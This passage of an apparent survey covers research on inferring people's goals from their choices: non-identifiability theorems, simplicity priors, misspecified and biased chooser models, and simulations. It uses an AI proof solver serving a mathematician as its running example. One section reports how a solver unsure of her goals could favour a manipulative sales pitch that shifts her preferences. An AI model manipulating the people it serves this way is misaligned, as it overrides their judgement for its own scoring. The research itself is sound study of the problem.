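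Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the person's full policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise. The analyst would therefore learn nothing more by watching her act. A real log covers only a small part of a policy, so it leaves at least as much uncertainty about her goals as the full policy would.

Changing the environment does not help here either, although it does when the chooser model is known. If a company withdraws half of all adopted proofs, the mathematician's response is another part of her policy. The indifferent planner returns that response too, so the pair still fits perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this ambiguity to the two kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished.

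The analyst's conclusion can depend heavily on prior beliefs about the planner. Suppose an analyst thinks the mathematician is equally likely to want short proofs or long ones, and considers only two planners, one that picks the best option and one that picks the worst. If the analyst gives the first planner a probability of 90 per cent, then seeing her adopt the shortest proof makes it 90 per cent likely that she wants short proofs. A thousand more such choices leave the figure at 90 per cent, because she would make the same choices if she wanted long proofs and always picked the worst option. If the analyst had instead given each planner a probability of 50 per cent, the figure would stay at 50 per cent.

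A solver that acts on the wrong reward could do a great deal of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this from work by Everitt and colleagues (2017). The regret of a solver's policy is the best return that any policy could achieve minus the return that this one achieves, both measured by the person's true reward. Write μ for the solver's policy. Then

max over *R* of Reg(μ, *R*) ≥ ½ × (max over all policies μ′ and rewards *R* of Reg(μ′, *R*)).

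Whatever the solver does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. Suppose it must deliver either a short proof or a constructive one, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the mathematician. Its regret is largest, at 2, if it delivers a proof worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A solver that always delivers the short proof risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its average regret is at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less. Adding the option of delivering nothing would not help, since that could be what she hates most.

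The bound shows that a solver with no information about the planner cannot guarantee good results. It does not predict how badly a real solver would do, because it covers the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones.

### Whether simplicity can pick out the right pair

Other "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning show that no method works well if every hypothesis is equally likely. Researchers usually get around these theorems by favouring simple hypotheses. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule them out.

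Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Given any compatible pair, the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" produces the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
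2. Given the policy, short instructions build each degenerate pair. For example, "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" defines the greedy pair's reward function.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The amount meant by "slightly" depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their result for what they call *c*-reasonable languages, in which these constructions add at most *c* bits. The proof works for any *c*. There is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, so it is a judgement that *c* is small in every language worth using. That judgement seems safe for ordinary programming languages, where each construction takes a few lines.

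A second result is that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and again adds at most *c* bits. The negative of a planner, −*p*, does with any reward what *p* would do with the opposite reward, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Suppose the sensible account of the mathematician is that she wants clear, correct proofs and usually recognises them, but odd notation sometimes misleads her. The reversed account is that she wants obscure, faulty proofs but is so bad at getting them that she nearly always chooses clear, correct ones. Both accounts predict the same choices, including those she makes when the notation is odd.

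Two pairs can have comparable complexity in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, differing by at most *c* bits, and still have very different probabilities. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. This does little to distinguish mirror images, however, because a program that searches for the largest number is about as short as one that searches for the smallest. Which of the two accounts is a few bits shorter depends on the arbitrary choice of programming language.

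Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time does not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple favours the degenerate pairs, because each has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could then combine degenerate pairs, for example by modelling the mathematician as acting from habit on weekdays and greedily at weekends.

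### Whether the sensible account is more complex

These results show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. A rule of simplicity would therefore select one of them over the sensible pair if the sensible pair were considerably more complex. The results don't prove that it is, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture so and give mostly qualitative arguments for it.

They argue that human error takes a lot of information to describe. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of a sensible pair has to include the size of such errors in every situation. The degenerate pairs need almost no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy pairs contain no errors and the anti-greedy pair contains the same error at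 every step.

They add that people disagree about what is rational. Judgements differ between and within cultures, and a person may change her mind when someone argues with her or asks the questions in a different order. Choosing one sensible pair therefore seems to require information that is not in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour without finding one.

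Even if all of this is true, the sensible pair could still be the simplest. Suppose the shortest program for the mathematician's behaviour stores what she wants and how she plans, then combines them. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be only slightly more complex, because they contain the policy and the shortest way to write down the policy would be that same program. The complexity of human error would make no difference, because every account has to reproduce the errors in her behaviour.

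The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions. In one, the universe began empty and a single law lists everything that ever happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole of history and the laws add nothing. Both are easy to construct from a complete history of the universe, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

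*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives a good reply to the comparison with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, a physicist can use either one. But a solver that acts on the sensible account of the mathematician looks for clear proofs, while one that acts on the mirror image looks for obscure ones. The mathematician's goals remain unknown even given her full policy, which already covers what she would do under other conditions. This answers a physicist who may object that she also wants to know what would have happened under other conditions, which a list of events cannot tell her.

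The reply does not rescue the conjecture, whose best remaining support is the point about errors. A sensible pair determines both what the mathematician does and how far each action falls short of her goals, so its program must be about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. It can be as short as a program for the behaviour alone only if some short rule gets from that program to the shortfalls. Nobody has found such a rule, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a rule can be short and still be impossible to carry out. For example, "find the shortest program for her behaviour and look inside it" is a short rule, but no algorithm can find the shortest program in general.

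There is also little reason to expect the shortest program to contain a reward. The mathematician's behaviour comes from a brain, and the shortest description of that behaviour may involve neurons and a personal history, without any part that represents what she wants. Somebody would still have to decide whether her impatience with long proofs is a taste to satisfy or a weakness to correct.

The conjecture is therefore open. The one-line theorem is beyond dispute, and the results about degenerate and mirror-image pairs hold in any language that gives simple constructions short descriptions. Together they show that the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is not guaranteed to contain her goals. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that Occam's razor is insufficient, which depends either on the conjecture or on treating a difference of a few bits as negligible.

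### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about them, although the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

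One candidate assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-greedy pair and the mirror image of the sensible account. It also rules out the indifferent pair, since nobody can do better than chance when every outcome is worth 0. It doesn't rule out the greedy pair. Assuming that people sometimes make mistakes would, but another pair could take its place, such as one that treats a single adoption last March as a mistake and everything else she did as her goal. Vague assumptions about rationality may therefore not be enough to identify a person's goals.

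Asking the mathematician why she passed over B still requires assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says that she misread the proof, an analyst has to assume that she is reporting an error and not, for example, covering up a change of taste. Most people would make that assumption without noticing it. An observer with no model of people would need another source for it, perhaps a language model trained on human writing.

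Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate another source of assumptions. Alice calls with a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both fit her call.

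Her reasoning would distinguish the two cases. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could see these steps might therefore identify her goal, which her action alone does not reveal. But the observer would have to know which step represents her chance of winning, and the paper offers no way to establish this for a human brain. An adoption log may record reading times and edits, but these are at best weak evidence of such steps.

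The solver's own influence on people makes normative assumptions more important. Suppose the solver's sales pitch persuades the mathematician to adopt proofs she would otherwise have declined. Her choices are equally consistent with her wanting those proofs and with the pitch having overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a solver that is unsure between the two could favour manipulation. In an example with invented values, the mathematician achieves 0.600 by the standard of her ordinary goals if she is left alone. After the pitch she pursues something easy, which scores 1 by the standard of her new goals and 0.598 by the old standard. If the solver gives the new standard even a 1 per cent probability of being the right one, the pitch has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598 ≈ 0.602, which is more than 0.600, so the solver makes the pitch.

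### When the chooser model is nearly right

Analysts usually know more about the chooser than the theorem assumes. They usually start with a roughly correct model of how the person chooses and hope to infer roughly correct goals. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard chooser models before an analyst draws wrong conclusions about the reward. They examine whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one and, if not, how far apart the two are.

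An example shows why the kind of departure from rationality matters. Suppose the mathematician values a short proof at 2, a constructive proof at 1 and a general proof at 0. The analyst assumes Boltzmann noise with σ = 1, knows how often she adopts each proof when offered all three, and sets the lowest inferred value to 0.

| How she really chooses | Inferred values (short, constructive, general) | Effect on a solver that serves only her |
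|---|---|---|
| With Boltzmann noise, but σ is 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | None, since only the units have changed |
| Takes the best proof 80% of the time and each of the others 10% | 2.08, 0, 0 | It knows her favourite but not how she ranks the other two |
| With Boltzmann noise and σ = 1, but coming first in the list adds 3 to a proof's appeal, and the general proof always comes first | 1, 0, 2 | It takes her least favourite proof for her favourite |

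The chooser model is wrong in every row, but when the solver can deliver any of the three proofs, only the list-order effect makes it deliver the wrong one. Whether an analyst can tolerate an error in the chooser model therefore depends on how the inferred values will be used, as with the ambiguities that remain under a correct model.

A small departure in behaviour can also produce a large error in the inferred values. If the mathematician discards 0.1 per cent of the proofs she adopts, the logit formula implies that she values using a proof ln(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9 more than discarding it. If occasional misclicks raise the figure to 1 per cent, a change of less than one percentage point, the inferred gap falls by a third, to ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

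A better understanding of psychology would reduce such errors, but Skalse and Abate think eliminating them is unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. Restricting an AI solver to mathematics does not make the domain narrow in this sense, because the mathematician's deadlines, co-author and reading habits still affect every choice she makes.

### Goals that look different on different days

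Psychologists have closely studied how people's discounting of future rewards departs from the standard models. In those models discounting is exponential, so a reward's weight is multiplied by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Human behaviour fits hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward *t* steps away has weight 1/(1 + *kt*) for some positive *k*. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examine what an analyst can infer about people who discount this way.

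Their example is a gym membership, but the same numbers can describe a mathematician deciding whether to adopt a long constructive proof. Adopting the proof takes 1 unit of effort, studying it the next day takes 16, and understanding it on the third day is worth 30. With *k* = 1, the discount weights for the three days are 1, ½ and ⅓. On the first day, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. On the second day, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather drop it. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals like this.

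The same goals and the same discounting can lead to three different records, depending on how she deals with the reversal. If she does not foresee it, she adopts the proof and then discards it. If she foresees it and can't prevent it, she never adopts the proof. If she can commit herself on the first day, she adopts the proof and studies it.

The same record can also come from different goals. A second mathematician might enjoy collecting proofs, so that adopting one is worth 1 to her, while the effort of studying one is worth −40. She adopts the proof and discards it, just as the first mathematician does when she does not foresee the reversal. But on the first day, the first mathematician's best plan is to study the proof, while the collector's is to adopt it and not study it. Even an analyst who knew exactly how both women discount and plan could not tell from these choices which of them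 needs help with studying.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem extends to all non-exponential discounting: inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. When people discount exponentially, most kinds of data are sufficient to identify an optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same. The meaning of "optimal" is also unclear here, because the mathematician's judgement on the first day conflicts with her judgement on the second, and choosing between them requires another normative assumption.

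### Models of limited rationality in economics

Economists have tried to make the problem manageable by allowing only specific departures from rational choice. Even the best possible data would not identify preferences in some of their models. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, study the limited-attention model of Masatlioglu and colleagues, a variant in which long menus overwhelm people, and a shortlisting model in which people discard some options by one criterion and choose among the rest by another.

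They consider someone who chooses in a circle. Suppose the mathematician takes proof A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three are on offer. Three proofs allow no other menus, so there is nothing more to observe. Her choices fit the shortlisting model in 12 ways, the limited-attention model in 11 and the overwhelmed variant in 6. Many of these explanations imply different preferences. Under limited attention, she may rank A first but overlook it when C is the only alternative. In the overwhelmed variant, she may rank A last and take it from the full menu because she notices nothing else there. Together, the two attention models allow five of the six possible rankings.

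Akgün and Gerasimou also analyse an experiment in which 277 members of a knitting website chose between four dresses from all 11 possible menus. For 195 of them, a single ranking explained every choice. The limited-attention model explained 75 of the other 82, but in an average of 1,932 ways per person. Four dresses have only 24 rankings, so most of these explanations differ in what the person noticed, not in what she liked. Among explanations that share a ranking, Akgün and Gerasimou keep those in which the person notices the most, which leaves about eight per person. The ordinary rational model did not fit these 82 people exactly, but it usually gave a single ranking once the researchers treated one or two choices as mistakes.

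A perfect fit can be less informative than an imperfect one. In a second experiment, with five ponchos and 16 of the 26 possible menus, the limited-attention model fitted every participant, but it also fitted all 10,000 random choosers that the researchers simulated.

Stronger assumptions can restore identification. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that a person deliberates with probability α and otherwise chooses quickly. When she deliberates, she always takes the best option on the menu. When she chooses quickly, she takes each option with probability proportional to a fixed weight *w*, which may reflect how noticeable or familiar it is. The probability that she takes option *x* from menu *S* is therefore

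(1 − α) *w*(*x*)/Σ *w*(*y*) + α if *x* is the best option in *S*, and the first term alone if it is not.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that how often the chooser picks each option from menus of two and three determines her ranking, α and the weights, once the weights add up to 1. They use the change in the odds between two options when a third is added. Fast choices alone would leave those odds unchanged, so any change comes from deliberation.

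Their example has four options, which could be four proofs. If the model is right, B is the mathematician's favourite, even though she takes it only 40 per cent of the time against any single rival. She takes A over C 60 per cent of the time, but when A, B and C are all on offer, she takes B in 11 sessions out of 35 and A and C in 12 each. Adding C raises the odds of B against A from 2:3 to 11:12, and adding B lowers the odds of A against C from 3:2 to even. Under the model, the second change means that A was her deliberate choice over C and that B replaced it. The full solution has α = 0.2 and a weight for B that is a third of each rival's. It predicts that she will take B most often when all four proofs are on offer, in 28 per cent of sessions against 24 per cent for each of the others.

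To reach this result, an analyst must assume that α is the same for every menu, that deliberation never goes wrong and that the weights are fixed. The log must also contain every pair and every trio often enough to measure the frequencies, which is difficult when a solver writes new outputs for each query.

Even then, the analyst cannot tell from the frequencies whose ranking they have found. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise ignores it. If the solver's interface recommends one proof on each menu, B may top the solver's ranking rather than the mathematician's.

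## Simulations in which the chooser's true goals are known

To test how well an inference method works on a finite record, researchers must compare the goals it infers with the true ones. They do not know real people's true goals, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why asking people does not solve the problem. An experimenter who collected people's own reports of what they want would have to assume something about how biases affect those reports, and could not tell from the experiment if that assumption was wrong.

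Researchers program a simulated chooser with a known reward function and a known bias, give its choices to an inference method, and score the reward function that the method recovers. Some compare the inferred reward values with the true ones, some check how much probability the method assigns to the true reward function, and others let a planner act on the inferred reward and measure how much of the true reward it collects. These tests measure the error exactly, but only for biases that researchers thought to program.

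### Inferring goals and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early method for inferring goals, beliefs and biases at the same time. Their simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. They discount hyperbolically, so a doughnut is more tempting when it is close. A "naive" walker does not foresee this, so she heads for the vegetarian café on a route past the doughnut shop and ends up going into the doughnut shop instead. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

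The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, discount rates, noise levels and types of walker are, given the route. In one example, a walker eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Counting visits suggests that she prefers doughnuts, but the method gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she took the long way round on her café trip. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent judged that she preferred the café. Given the reported margin of 7 percentage points, the judges were about evenly split, which is still far from the result of counting visits.

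These trips had no true answer to score against, so Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard, and they say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their method also needs a list of possible biases in advance, and some explanations that people found natural, such as wanting a change from the café, were not on the list. The method starts by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely.

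Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without such a list. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed actions. They still needed assumptions, because any reward can fit any behaviour if there are no limits on how the person plans. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that they knew her rewards in some of the tasks or that she was close to optimal. When they assumed she was close to optimal, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before fitting it to her actions.

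The test used 12 simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. One was optimal, and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a step would lead. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added. An optimal planner then pursued the inferred reward, and the score is the share of the maximum possible reward that it collected.

| What the method assumed about the person | Average score |
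|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither form of help | 2.6% |

Without help, the method recovered rewards that were almost worthless, but it predicted what people would do after the researchers moved the walls better than the other versions did. For the optimal person, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. An analyst with only an adoption log has to judge methods by their predictions, and would therefore have picked the one that recovered people's rewards least accurately.

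Learning the bias looks more promising than Shah and colleagues suggest, provided that someone can supply thousands of tasks with known rewards or can be confident that people are nearly optimal. They were disappointed with it because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. For the optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the networks about 87. The exact planner, which assumed near-optimal behaviour, scored higher than the network trained on known rewards for all six people without noise, including the biased ones. But it scored lower for five of the six noisy people, and real people are noisy. For the person whose only fault was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner scored 8.7 per cent and the network 91.4.

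### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person is often harder to understand than someone with a bias. They modelled each bias by altering one part of the calculation a rational person uses to value her actions. For example, a short-sighted person gives later rewards too little weight, and an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. Their main test used 20 random environments with ten states each. In each environment, three states could each give one of four rewards, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias exactly and updated its beliefs about her rewards by Bayes' rule.

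After 30 observed steps, the observer had learned more from a biased person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except one. In that bias, each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the last.

A rational person may make the same choice under different goals. Suppose a solver offers a mathematician a partial proof today or a full proof tomorrow. The full proof is worth 10 to her, and an observer wants to know whether the partial proof is worth 4 or nothing. If she plans ahead, she waits in either case. If she ignores tomorrow, she takes the partial proof only if it is worth something to her, so the observer can infer its value from her choice.

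In a driving simulation, an observer learned more about the driver's goals when she planned less far ahead. The driver had one of four reward functions, so the observer could learn at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 units. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much she valued speed. The observer then gained 0.696 units, about as much as from ruling out two of the four reward functions.

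Chan and colleagues compared each bias, at its most helpful strength, with the rational person, but many other strengths made inference harder. There is no reason to expect a real person's bias to have the most helpful strength.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), a theoretical study of yes-or-no decisions, shows that an observer can more easily learn how a person weighs different mistakes when that person is less sure of the facts. Suppose the mathematician thinks adopting a wrong proof is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. She should then adopt a proof only if she is more than 90 per cent sure it is correct. If every proof were obviously right or wrong, she would make the same choices however she weighed the two mistakes. An observer could therefore learn her threshold only from her decisions about doubtful proofs, and would have to know how doubtful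 she found them.

The observer must know about a bias to benefit from it. When Chan and colleagues made the observer assume Boltzmann noise but gave the person a different bias, the observer could do worse than if it had seen nothing. They scored observers by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer that considers 64 reward functions equally likely scores ln 64 ≈ 4.2. One that grows confident in the wrong answer and gives the true function a probability of one in a thousand scores ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a large one. An observer that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

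This penalty was much larger than the differences between the biases when the observer knew them. In many cases, though, an observer that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one using the Boltzmann assumption. Knowing that a person was short-sighted also helped, even when the observer assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. For someone analysing an adoption log, finding out which kinds of mistake people make may therefore be more useful than measuring any one of them precisely.

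### What a slightly wrong chooser model can cost

In those tests, the observer's model was often quite wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the effect of a model that is only slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the probabilities differ. They measure the error in the inferred goals by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

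Hong and colleagues prove that a tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can, in the worst case, lead to badly wrong conclusions about their goals. If actions vary continuously, then for any model and any finite set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose goals the analyst infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

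In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she likes high or low numbers. The analyst sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is high. In fact θ is close to 0, and people with such a low θ are very strongly attracted to a tiny interval around the number she picked. The interval is so narrow that this attraction barely changes their overall behaviour, so the analyst's model is nearly right.

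The proof works only if the quirk is exactly where the observations are, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. It also requires a continuous range of actions, because a choice among, say, three candidate proofs has no tiny interval that could contain a quirk.

Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring result under two conditions. The first is that the data would identify the reward parameters if the analyst had the right model of the chooser, which excludes cases where the parameters remain ambiguous even under a correct model. The second is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. This means an action's probability cannot fall as a reward rises and then increase again. Even simple tasks can violate this condition. In a grid of nine squares, they found a reward for which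 going up was best at values from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between.

If both conditions hold, then on average

squared error in the goals ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence between the model and the person.

With unlimited data, the analyst picks the parameters that minimise the model's divergence from the person's behaviour. Let *D* be the divergence at the true parameters. Since a divergence is never negative, the analyst's parameters can lower it by at most *D*. If the true parameters are a distance *d* from the analyst's, then because of the curvature they fit worse by at least (*c*/2)*d*². So (*c*/2)*d*² is at most *D*, and *d*² is at most 2*D*/*c*.

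The strength of this guarantee depends on *c*. In the earlier example, the mathematician's misclicks raise her discard rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so an analyst who ignores them infers a gap of 4.6 between using and discarding a proof instead of 6.9. The divergence is only about 0.014, which makes the model look excellent, but *c* is about 0.001 because the probability of such a rare action changes very little with the size of the gap. The bound therefore allows a squared error of up to 28, while the actual squared error is 5.3. Although the bound is linear, it can be too loose to help when people almost never take one of the options.

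In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred goals grew smoothly with errors in the model of the player. They used gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, had false beliefs about how their actions worked, or had not finished learning the game.

The researchers also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people. The method had to infer the position of the landing pad, which the researchers knew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in more of the imitation policy. The inferred position became steadily more accurate, and no small error in the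 model caused a large error in the inferred goal.

This is better evidence than a made-up bias provides, but the result at the end of the curve was certain in advance, because a model made entirely of the imitation matches the behaviour it has to explain. The analyst also needs a model of how people fly towards each possible pad. Building one requires flights whose target is already known, much as Shah and colleagues needed tasks with known rewards.

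### Choosers who are still learning what they like

The simulated people described so far have known their own tastes. Someone new to a solver, though, may adopt constructive proofs for a month before she learns that she prefers short ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They prove what an observer can infer about such a person when the observer sees only her choices, while she also experiences how good each one was. They did not test these mathematical results on people.

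One kind of learner has "no regret", which means that her average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can find her favourite by assuming that she wants whatever she took last time. If her total loss after *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), the observer's total loss is at most 1 + *f*(*T*). With *f*(*T*) = √*T*, for example, the observer loses at most 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

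No method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the mathematician's reward function. Once she has settled on short proofs, she may never again choose between a constructive proof and a general one, in which case the log does not show how she ranks them.

The other kind of learner becomes Boltzmann-rational as her estimates of the rewards improve. She keeps taking every option now and then, so the observer can count her choices and apply the logit formula. Suppose she chooses at random among three proofs for her first 100 sessions and then takes them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The true gap between her first and second choices is again 0.69. The observer's estimate is 0.64 after 1,000 sessions and 0.69 after 10,000, because the random sessions are by then only 1 per cent of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer knows how noisy she is and what her rewards add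 up to. Whether an observer can also do well by their other measures, such as matching this learner's choice probabilities, is still a matter of conjecture.

### Users who misperceive results

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who misperceive the results of their choices, so experience does not correct their mistakes. A simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success that she does not know. On each round, she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a rule known as Thompson sampling. She then updates her beliefs based on the result she perceives. The observer sees only which options she picks.

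Suppose she has a fixed bias: she perceives a success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to her to succeed with probability

ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ).

In one of the simulations, *u* was 0.75 and *v* was 0.15:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
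| Success rate as she perceives it | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world where the second row gives the true success rates. If both users start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of picking each option and, whichever they pick, the same probability of perceiving a success. If they perceive the same result, their beliefs still match afterwards, so the same reasoning applies to the next round. Any given sequence of choices is therefore as likely from one user as from the other, however long the record.

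The researchers tested two standard machine-learning classifiers and a rule that approximated the best possible one on simulated records. Each classified users as biased or unbiased with an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003. Given the proof, any other result would have indicated a mistake in the code.

This ambiguity does not always matter to someone who wants to help the user. If *u* is larger than *v*, better options still look better to her, and she will tend to settle on the best one. If *v* is larger, worse options look better. In another simulated setting, *u* was 0.3 and *v* was 0.8, so an option that succeeded 60 per cent of the time seemed to her to succeed 50 per cent of the time, while one that succeeded 20 per cent of the time seemed to succeed 70 per cent of the time. A solver that learned from her choices would keep giving her the worse option.

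The theorem also depends on the observer not seeing the results. In the simulations, an observer who saw them could tell the two kinds of user apart. An automatic proof checker gives a solver only part of this information. It shows which proofs were correct, but not which ones turned out to be useful to the mathematician.

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The user perceives every success correctly, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes. They prove that, under certain starting beliefs, she has a positive probability of sticking with an inferior option for ever. In a simulation with four options, biased users started with a high opinion of an inferior option and a low opinion of the others. After 1,000 rounds, they had lost 17 times as much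 as unbiased users. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, they were stuck on the inferior option, which succeeded half the time, when another succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

An observer could try to expose this bias by making an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user would notice and switch, while a user with confirmation bias would see successes and stay. Biechy and colleagues tried two versions. In the harsher one, the observer also forces the user to keep picking the option, and 16 rounds were enough to classify 95 per cent of users correctly. In the milder one, the option fails only when the user picks it voluntarily. Reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered about 10 deliberate failures on average instead of 16. The theorem for the harsher version guarantees success only after 260 rounds.

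The same test can fail for a fixed bias. If *v* is 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so she perceives forced failures as an unbiased user does, and the two users remain indistinguishable.

| | Fixed bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Observer only watches choices | Cannot detect it | Unknown |
| Observer forces failures | Cannot detect it if *v* = 0; no guarantee otherwise | Can detect it if it is strong enough |

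The bias in the main test was so extreme that, by the researchers' formula, the user began by mistaking about 99.97 per cent of the option's failures for successes. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that she began by mistaking about 89 per cent, the milder test had not separated the users after 600 rounds, whereas the harsher one did so in 24. They also had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, play the user. It reported failures as successes more often as its stated confidence rose, but at most 35 per cent of the time.

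They did not test any of this on human users, and they say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in a real product. They would also prohibit fabricated results. They think safe tests would need users' consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that users can verify.

The test is also hard to apply to goals because it is valid only if every user wants whichever option succeeds most often. Suppose a solver made its constructive proofs fail 16 times in a row and the mathematician kept asking for them. The test would classify her as biased, but she may have noticed every failure and still want a constructive proof enough to try again.

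## Experiments that compare people's choices with their goals

To compare real people's choices with their goals, an experimenter needs a separate measure of the goals. The simplest method is to ask people what they want. Some researchers instead pay people and assume they want more money, while others tell people what to aim for. Another method is to measure whether a tool does what its users believe it does.

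### Consistent choices and good choices

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013, published in the American Economic Review in 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested the axioms of consistent choice on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed between decisions. After each decision, a computer picked one of the accounts, with equal chances, and the participant got only the points in that account. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 decisions and paid the participant €0.25 for each point from it.

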